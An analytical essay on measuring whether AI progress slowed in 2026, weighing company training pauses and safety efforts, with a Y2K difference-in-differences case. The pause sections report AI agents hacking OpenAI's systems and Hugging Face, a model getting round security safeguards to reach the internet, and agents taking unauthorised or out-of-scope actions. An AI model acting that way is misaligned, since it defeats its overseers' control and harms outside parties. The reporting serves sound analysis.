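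Even an accurate time horizon can suggest a slowdown that never happened. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs to calculate that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon of an AI that improved at a constant rate would rise quickly through the first range and then seem to slow down.

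METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons implied by models' index scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. AI progress could therefore be accelerating on tests but only gradual in real work. These figures aren't yet evidence of a slowdown, because nobody has comparable ones from earlier years.

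### Predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. If the words that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Raising that chance to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

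Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The limit would bind Anthropic, but the first objection fits what happened in 2024, when scores on Epoch's index accelerated as companies turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems rather than predicting text. The third objection follows from the first, because a company that had reached the limit could leave its model's text prediction alone and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead. Anyone relying on perplexity would then report a slowdown while the models kept improving.

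### Models that nobody outside has seen

Release dates are public and exact, but a company has a model before it releases it to customers. If the company holds back a finished model for safety testing, it can meanwhile use the model for its own research, so a delayed release doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed. Conversely, if a company halts training, outsiders may see no sign of it until months later, when the model fails to appear.

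METR made its estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace from inside the company, where its staff worked for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the index, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's large Mythos model appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic had previously estimated about 1.7, and Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

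Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4, and under other reasonable analysis choices it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A company could slow down or speed up considerably and still be within that range.

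### Slower than what?

Whether progress appears to have slowed can depend on the choice of baseline, the assumed path of progress without the action. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, the estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the old trend ends. If it ends at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's scores went from rising 15.5 points a year to rising 28.8, or 1.86 times the old rate. If it ends one model later, at Opus 4.6, the new rate is 4.28 times the old one. A later rate of 30 points a year would look like steady progress under the first estimate and a sharp slowdown under the second.

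On the public index too, whether progress seems to have slowed depends on the baseline. If the older trend of about 6 points a year had continued, the record in November 2026 would have been about 146. Extending the line through the reasoning models gives 168. Someone who assumed that the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly did, would have expected about 183. The actual record of 174 is 28 points ahead of the first baseline, six ahead of the second and nine behind the third. Epoch's researchers tried eight curves on their data, and several fitted well, so they could not settle on one growth rate. A straight line and a rising curve may fit past data almost equally well and still lead to very different judgments of the coming year.

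A baseline can also change when a comparison is reported secondhand. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, November 2026) described the recent pace as twice as fast as "a year ago", which would be November 2025, a month after METR's comparison period ended.

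The growth rate of a total can also change when the growth rates of its parts don't. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even though each company was growing about as fast as before.

Anthropic wrote down its baseline beforehand. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as twice the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

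### Could anyone see a six-week delay?

Anthropic's delay in 2026 lasted six weeks. If progress everywhere stopped for that long and then resumed at its old pace, the measures would fall short by the amounts below.

| Measure | Progress in six weeks | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 1.6 points, at 14 a year | 5 points between the last two records |
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | About 27 per cent, doubling every four months | From 5.3 to 66 hours for one model |
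| Computing power sold per quarter | About 11 per cent, doubling every nine months | Growth of about 26 per cent in a typical quarter |
| Dates of record-setting releases | 42 days | Gaps of 16 to 104 days |

A six-week difference is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation on any measure. A single model's score on Epoch's index is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in one version of the index and 153.06 in another, a difference equal to more than three weeks of progress. On Anthropic's version, the LessWrong user dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seemed to be two versions of the same model (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Chip figures are no steadier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled in a single quarter.

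Some past delays were longer than six weeks, and no one needed a pause to explain them. GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 that was 2.2 points below the trend, or eight weeks late. Claude Fable 5 then set a record on 9 June 2026 that still stood in Epoch's data on 1 September. By then the record was ten weeks behind the trend, and someone might well have announced a slowdown, but by 9 November the record was five months ahead.

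The bottom of Epoch's range for new records gives a rough idea of what the index could detect. In November 2026 the bottom was 3.5 points below the line, which is three months of progress. If the record were on the line and all the leading companies stopped completely, the record would fall below the range after about three months. At half speed this would take six months, and at three-quarters speed about a year. But the record is now well above the line. If nobody had improved on 174 after 9 November, the record would have stayed within the range until about August 2027.

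Those figures cover the whole industry. The index tracks whichever company is leading, so a pause at one company may not show up in it. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, Google DeepMind set two, and Anthropic set one.

Public data could therefore reveal an industry-wide stop that lasted for most of a year, and perhaps a shorter one if it began when the record was close to the trend. If the pace only halved, the slowdown would have to last longer to be detected. A six-week delay at a single company is far too small to show up in public data, so evidence for it has to come from the company's own schedules and training records.

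### Slowdowns that have nothing to do with safety

Even a visible slowdown could have many causes. Chip makers may be unable to keep up with demand. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the bottleneck was fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins the parts of a chip together, rather than the processors themselves. New data centres may also have to wait for power, since AI already draws tens of gigawatts of electricity, comparable to the state of New York.

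Local politics can also delay data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about utility bills, water and air pollution. If the loss of those data centres slows AI in 2028, the voters will have slowed it whether or not they were worried about dangerous AI.

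American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, largely for national security. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Such chip shortages can hold back Chinese developers without slowing gains in the best public AI results, because American companies (counting Google DeepMind as American) have set every record since 2024.

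Money may also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate by the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding, so a rise in interest rates could slow AI as much as a safety law could.

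Progress could also slow because research gets harder. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, though it might speed up instead. If the guess had been right, the slowdown would have come at about the same time as the companies' safety pauses, and many people would have credited the pauses. So far there is little sign of a slowdown. METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic for the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

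Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that fast progress slows itself down, and describes three ways this could happen. The first, which Leicht considers the weakest, is that a company whose product suddenly sells has to hire marketing, support and legal staff, and may lose the culture that made its research good. The second is the limited supply of chips. Each year's supply depends mostly on decisions made well before that year, so as AI becomes more useful, more of the chips go to serving customers and fewer are left for developing the next model. If an AI agent can work coherently for twice as long and people use it twice as much, it needs four times the computing power.

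The third is public anger, which Leicht expects to be worse when change is sudden. Machines took over weaving quickly, and weavers rose up violently. Farming changed more slowly, which gave people time to move to cities and find other work. A government facing sudden change would probably crack down, even in a race with China.

The evidence for this is mixed. The votes against data centres are the kind of reaction Leicht predicted. But in the past year the capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing capacity, which eases the competition for chips, and AI progress at Anthropic has accelerated despite the strain of rapid growth. Leicht doubted that AI would speed up AI research enough to escape these limits, and conceded that the argument would be less persuasive to readers who expect it to. METR's estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic has since strengthened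 those readers' case.

If Leicht is nevertheless right about the years ahead, forecasts of very fast progress will tend to be wrong even if nobody acts on their warnings. A safety pause would also achieve less than its length suggests, because it would relieve some of the pressure that was about to slow AI anyway. Delays caused by public anger are especially hard to classify. Voters may want a law against new data centres because of their electricity bills, while the legislators who pass it talk about the risk of extinction. Data on AI progress would show the same delay whichever motive was behind the law.

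## Have safety efforts slowed AI, or sped it up?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on every AI developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no leading company stopped, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that summer. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter that the training was already under way. The letter therefore hadn't stopped it, though the dates alone might suggest that it had.

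Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter came too early. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he wrote in September 2026 that the models of 2023 couldn't act as coherent agents, and that studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. When he wrote this, Anthropic and OpenAI had both already stopped some of their training.

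Public measures of AI progress are too coarse to show such short delays, so the evidence has to come from the companies. The July and August entries below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its later post *Research acceleration* (2026). *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's first pause, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports OpenAI's September delay. Amodei announced the last delay himself, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him.

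| When in 2026 | What stopped | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | OpenAI: the service its models trained in, and for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | AI agents had compromised its research systems |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra-class models outside high-security environments | Early evidence that Astra had critical hacking abilities |
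| Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The company wanted more evidence of alignment first |
| Disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic: training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most powerful models | A model had got round security safeguards and reached the internet |
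| November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

### Where OpenAI's computing power went

OpenAI's summer halts began after an internal test in which several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down its container service, the software that gives models a closed-off place to run code while they train. It soon restored the service with many restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their work to fit the new limits. In the meantime, computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

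The August limits covered only Astra-class models. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities. From then on, Astra could run only in environments with stricter security. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while that for other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI calculated that the rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

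These percentages also imply Astra's original share. If *A* is the computing power that Astra-class models had before the limits and *O* is what the others had, then 0.172*O* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *O* is about 2.9 times *A*. For every 100 chips in use before the limits, Astra-class models went from about 25 to 10 and the other models from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

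This is displacement inside a single company. Researchers who couldn't use chips for Astra found other uses for them, and OpenAI expects the same whenever a new rule leaves chips idle. The July halt left much less unrestricted work for the chips to move to, because it closed a service that all this training depended on. A company can easily work around a limit on one class of model, and the industry can work around a pause at one company in the same way. Nolan notes that a company that slows down too much risks losing customers to a rival with a more capable model.

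The 85 per cent applies only to chips. The limits may have slowed OpenAI's progress more than that figure suggests, because an hour of training on an older model probably does less for the next frontier model than an hour on Astra. But most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures. Part of what OpenAI cut after 7 August was therefore safety testing, so not all of the 59.2 per cent was lost work on making models more capable. The figures also cover only one week of reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether chips moved to pretraining or to serving customers.

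Other research at OpenAI didn't slow noticeably. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, the same month as the Astra limits. But the company's computing power had grown a good deal since 2025 and its researchers were using AI agents much more, so the figure might have been higher without the limits.

The new rules will continue to slow some work after the pauses end. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing power for the work itself. A company whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year adds 20 per cent in about ten weeks, so its monitored work would stay about ten weeks behind where it would otherwise be for as long as monitoring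 uses that much computing power. That lag is five times as long as the two-week pause, though it is a lag in computing power, not in ability.

### Catching up after a pause

A company that stops training for six weeks may finish less than six weeks late, because new chips keep arriving and researchers can use the time to improve the design of the training run. Suppose a run would take 90 days on the chips a company has in November, and its number of chips doubles every nine months. Six weeks later, the company has about 11 per cent more chips and can finish the run in 81 days, so the extra chips alone make up nine of the 42 days lost.

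Anthropic's delay applies only to pretraining, in which a model learns from large bodies of data, and its other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. Even if the true figure is three times as high, Anthropic will make up more than three-quarters of the delay.

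Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. A six-week delay may make Anthropic lose its lead without much changing the date when someone builds a dangerous model, because another company may build one first.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a measure that sounds smaller than the pretraining delay but may matter more. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait repeats with each such model, so the lost time adds up, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar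 work by about four. So far, Anthropic has only promised to try it as an experiment.

Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rest on the generous assumption that the law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He welcomes the idea but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group campaigns for such a slowdown, so it has no obvious reason to overstate what the companies are already doing and might understate it.

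A company can also delay training and still be moving faster than it was a year before. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the six-week delay alongside METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks and none of it was made up, a year at double speed would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old speed. The delay would still be a slowdown, because without it the year would have brought twice as much progress as one at the old speed.

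### Why the companies stopped

Warnings about AI deserve credit for a pause only if the company would have acted differently without them. The obvious cause of OpenAI's halt in July was the break-in. A software company that had never heard of AI risk would probably also shut down a program that had just attacked another business. Some people in the industry nevertheless credited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI if necessary. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator quoted by Nolan, asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter. But the employees wrote it in response to the wave of incidents, and OpenAI had shut down its service when it discovered what its own agents had done. The letter is very unlikely to have caused that first halt, though it may have made the companies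 more willing to extend their precautions or to talk about them.

OpenAI later went beyond cleaning up after a break-in by keeping its largest run on hold pending more evidence of alignment, a response to the worry that a more capable model could do worse. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how the companies thought about building larger models safely. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If years of warnings are the reason for that promise, they deserve part of the credit, but it took an incident to make the company act on it.

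The case for crediting earlier warnings is stronger for the limits of 7 August. OpenAI imposed them because Astra seemed to have reached a threshold that was already in its rulebook, and that rulebook might not have existed if people hadn't worried about dangerous abilities in advance. But the finding came less than three weeks after OpenAI had shut down its training service, when its staff were already tightening security. OpenAI might have taken the same test result less seriously at a calmer time.

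OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after imposing the limits. It then revised several of the published test scores, and Forlini (2026) found that some of the changes made Astra look better and Anthropic's models look worse. Outsiders can't tell how long the limits delayed Astra because they don't know when OpenAI would have released it otherwise. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI withheld its next Astra model at the end of September because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. Withholding a model costs sales, but an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product.

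Critics suspect that some of this caution was convenient. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing, because it can use the chips it frees up to serve customers, and a joint pause would also keep its rivals from getting ahead. The shortage may help explain why a joint pause looked attractive in September, but it can't explain the halts in July and August, because Siddiqui attributed it to heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI had only just launched.

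Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, and a reputation for safety could have helped or hurt them. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, which Axios presented as a public split with OpenAI. A little over two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training for several weeks. It was responding to two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Because a government body already knew about that incident, Anthropic had a reason to pause regardless of what it expected from investors. Nolan observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety, which may have encouraged at least the disclosure.

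Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the best candidate for a pause caused by warnings, because Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one lay behind it. He says its main purposes are to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. But Ball reports that Amodei had already named the break-in at Hugging Face in his September essay as one of two reasons he now wanted to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to help build better AI across the industry. His statement that no incident prompted the delay can therefore be true of Anthropic in November, even though an incident at OpenAI in July had helped persuade him that AI should slow down.

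A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was just an ordinary gap between runs. Anthropic might have finished pretraining several models and be moving on to reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if such a public statement were false. That makes an outright lie less likely, but employees might see nothing to report if the delay was genuine and happened to suit the schedule. A plan from before the decision, with a start date in November, would settle the question, and the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check one without publishing it.

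Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's rise can have many causes, and we can't tell from it why he made the decision. But it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, which fits Lifland's estimate better than Amodei's description.

Rivalry with China may have mattered too. A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, suspected that American companies had made distillation (training a cheaper model on a better model's answers) harder, and so had become less afraid of Chinese competitors. If so, the delay depended on a lead that safety work didn't create. Amodei had the same worries about alignment in earlier years, but acting on them was harder then.

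### The case that safety efforts sped AI up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders feared what powerful AI might do in the wrong hands. Valentine suggests that people worried about AI risk helped inspire Musk to create it. If so, that worry is one of the causes of the present race. Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also out of concern for safety. Two of the leading AI companies might therefore not exist if nobody had worried about AI.

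In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that safer practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. The strategy works best when the company is ahead of its rivals, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

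Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws others into both. He thinks this isn't worth it, because even Anthropic's best safety practices fall far short of what is needed. He points out that Amodei accepts that a company can still influence its rivals from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of the benefit.

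The usual defence is that someone else would build the same thing with less care. In RogerDearnaley's version, if AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast but only a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, Anthropic would double the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent by stopping alone. This assumes that rivals would be just as hurried without Anthropic. If they would take more time with one fewer competitor, their chance of success could rise above 60 per cent, and if it rose above 80 the argument would favour stopping. The comparison therefore depends on how much Anthropic hurries its rivals, which nobody has measured.

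Safety research itself may have sped AI up. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed with Amodei and others in 2017. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and training rewards the first model for outputs that the second scores highly. Christiano wanted a way to get AI to do things that people can judge but can't easily specify. The method also turned an erratic text predictor into something people would pay to use, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

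Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it had had little effect on the speed of AI, because companies could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers written by people. He argued that the method would matter more over time, but that it would also become increasingly certain that someone else would have invented it. He added that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more sudden change when they realized their mistake.

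He was assessing his own work, and he wrote before most of that year's rush for chips. If ChatGPT was only just good enough to impress the public, a small improvement could have greatly increased investment. But his point about imitation is serious, because a slightly worse chatbot might have set off the same rush a few months later.

During that rush, the computing power added each quarter grew sixfold in 2023. If it had grown 2.5-fold, Epoch AI's yearly figure for the period since, the industry would have needed about eleven more months to reach the level it had at the end of that year. That is about eight times as long as Anthropic's delay. How much of that speedup was due to safety efforts depends on whether OpenAI would have existed without them, and whether Google or someone else would soon have released a similar chatbot. ChatGPT may also be partly responsible for the 2.5-fold growth,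 in which case eleven months is too low.

OpenAI still gives safety as a reason for building AI faster. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues in part that such a system could also do alignment research. By mid-August, AI agents were already doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day its research staff worked. The company admits that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to AI that improves itself and stays aligned. If the agents turn out to be much better at making models capable than at making them safe, a project justified partly by safety will have left less time for safety research.

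But competition has also spread caution. Anthropic disclosed its first pause two weeks after OpenAI did. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on superintelligence, within hours of Amodei's essay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. A company that must decide alone each time has to weigh every week of delay against what its rivals will do in that week.

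### The net effect

A reasonable estimate is that the 2026 pauses alone slowed AI by between a few days and about ten weeks. The low end assumes, as Lifland's estimate does, that nearly all the work the companies stopped either moved elsewhere or was made up afterwards. The high end adds about four weeks for Anthropic's first pause to six weeks for its second, and assumes that Anthropic was leading throughout, that no rival used the time to overtake it, and that it made up none of the lost time. OpenAI's figures from August make such a complete loss hard to believe, and the true effect is probably less than a month. If Anthropic extends its delay in January, both ends of the range will move up.

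Warnings caused only part of that, since incidents set off most of the pauses. There is a stronger case that warnings drew people away from AI development, which is less visible than a pause. Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the July incidents became public, though this took people away from its products rather than its research. Over the years, safety worries have also kept some talented people from working on more capable AI, and nobody knows how much faster it would have advanced with their help.

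The net effect of safety efforts on the pace of AI since 2015 is too uncertain to give a useful range. If Google or another company would have started the race at about the same time without OpenAI, then founding OpenAI sped AI up by close to nothing, and safety efforts have probably slowed AI by a few weeks or months. If founding OpenAI brought the chip rush forward by a year, safety efforts have sped AI up, and all the pauses of 2026 together have undone only a small part of that. Evidence from 2026 can't show which is right, because the answer depends on what Google would have done in about 2022 without OpenAI.

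## Can comparing those who acted with those who did not settle it?

We can't observe how the past decade would have gone without OpenAI. But when a warning reaches many people and only some act on it, those who don't give some idea of what would have happened without the action. Researchers often make this comparison with a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose the river town has a neighbour that left its dyke alone, and both towns count the homes that flood each winter.

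| | Winter before | Winter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town that raised its dyke | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Neighbour that did not | 40 | 70 | +30 |

The neighbour had 30 more flooded homes than before, so the second winter was evidently worse. If the first town would also have had 30 more without the new dyke, its total would have been 90. It had 20, so the dyke saved 70 homes. Looking only at the first town would give an estimate of 40. The better estimate is the change in the group that acted minus the change in the group that didn't, or −40 − 30 = −70.

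The method assumes that both towns would have followed similar trends without the new dyke. The number of flooded homes in the neighbouring town rose by 30, or 75 per cent. The same increase in number would have meant 90 flooded homes in the first town, while the same percentage increase would have meant 105. Records of earlier winters can show which pattern the towns usually follow, but not whether it would have continued.

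The method also assumes that there is no spillover, meaning that what one town does has no effect on the other. If the neighbour lies downstream, the higher dyke may send it more water. Suppose this extra water flooded 20 of its homes. The worse winter then accounts for only 10 of the neighbour's 30 extra flooded homes, so the first town would have had 70 flooded homes without its new dyke. The dyke saved 50 homes there and flooded 20 next door, a net gain of 30, but the method still estimates that it saved 70. Spillover can also hide a benefit. If the first town had lent its neighbour pumps, the neighbour would have had fewer floods, and the first town's precautions would have looked less useful than they were.

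Finally, the town must not have acted because of the outcome the researcher is measuring. Councils tend to raise dykes after a terrible winter, and the winter after a terrible one is usually milder. If 60 flooded homes was unusually high for the town, some of the improvement would have come without the dykes. This is a form of selection, meaning that those who acted already differed from those who didn't.

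### What Y2K cost and what went wrong

The largest comparison of this kind concerns the Y2K computer fault. For decades programmers saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Umpleby (2001) suggested in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that Y2K be treated as a large-scale social experiment, because societies around the world faced the same threat at the same time. They also prepared for it very differently.

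Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of preparing at 300 to 500 billion dollars, though he warns that the evidence for this is poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the cost in the United States at about 100 billion dollars, including 8.5 billion spent by the federal government.

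Engineers found many faults by turning clocks forward. Thomas, who led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, describes a Swedish nuclear plant that tried this in 1998. The reactor's computers couldn't recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car factory, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. The British army's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. But most equipment had no such fault. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates and about three of those had a problem.

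After the date changed, the Senate committee collected reports of hundreds of failures, none causing serious disruption. Some American credit card companies billed customers twice, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A few failures did real harm. Thomas describes a computer system in nine British hospitals that miscalculated pregnant women's ages from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong test results, and some whose babies were at high risk of Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

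### Those who prepared little

Many experts had predicted that unprepared countries would suffer most, so the comparison is a fair test of their view. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that in November 1999 the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only in February 1999.

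Italy had no disaster. The Senate committee's list of problems there includes computer failures at courts in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999, and problems in the governments of 20 small towns.

Small American firms fared much the same. The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* reported a survey suggesting that as many as 1.5 million employers with at-risk computers planned to ignore the problem. According to Hoover's *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (2000), most of the small firms that didn't prepare apparently escaped serious trouble. On 3 January, the first working day of the year, a government help centre for small businesses received about 40 calls, roughly as many as on the preceding days. Well-prepared firms could hardly have done much better. In New Zealand, Scoop's *Survey shows smooth start to the new millennium* reported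 that none of the nearly 100 large businesses in a government survey had a Y2K problem on 1 January that stopped it from operating normally.

The prepared and the unprepared therefore suffered almost the same amount of serious disruption, though they may have differed in minor trouble. The Senate committee lists malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, which had run a much larger public campaign. But the two figures cover different kinds of firms, and the committee couldn't verify them. A proper difference-in-differences comparison would need counts of the same kinds of failure in similar firms before and after the date change, and apparently nobody collected them.

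Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been sceptical of the panic before 2000, concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He accepted that organisations should have repaired systems that had to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation. For nearly everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear.

Quiggin's argument also draws on evidence available before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, so there should have been roughly twice as many in 2000. But there were no reported failures of critical systems in 1999, even though some poorly prepared organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year. Quiggin therefore thought the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The lack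 of reported failures in 1999 was strong evidence against a collapse in 2000, though it couldn't rule out a few failures.

Quiggin also argued that English-speaking countries spent so much because managers who waited for systems to fail before fixing them risked blame and lawsuits. Repairing everything carried little risk for a manager, because a quiet new year would look like success. If he is right, the comparison between countries is more convincing, since fear of lawsuits has little to do with how vulnerable a country's computers were. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, found that spending was roughly proportional to a country's dependence on information technology. To the extent that this is true, the countries that spent the most also had the most to lose, and the comparison suffers from selection bias.

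### Why the unprepared may have escaped

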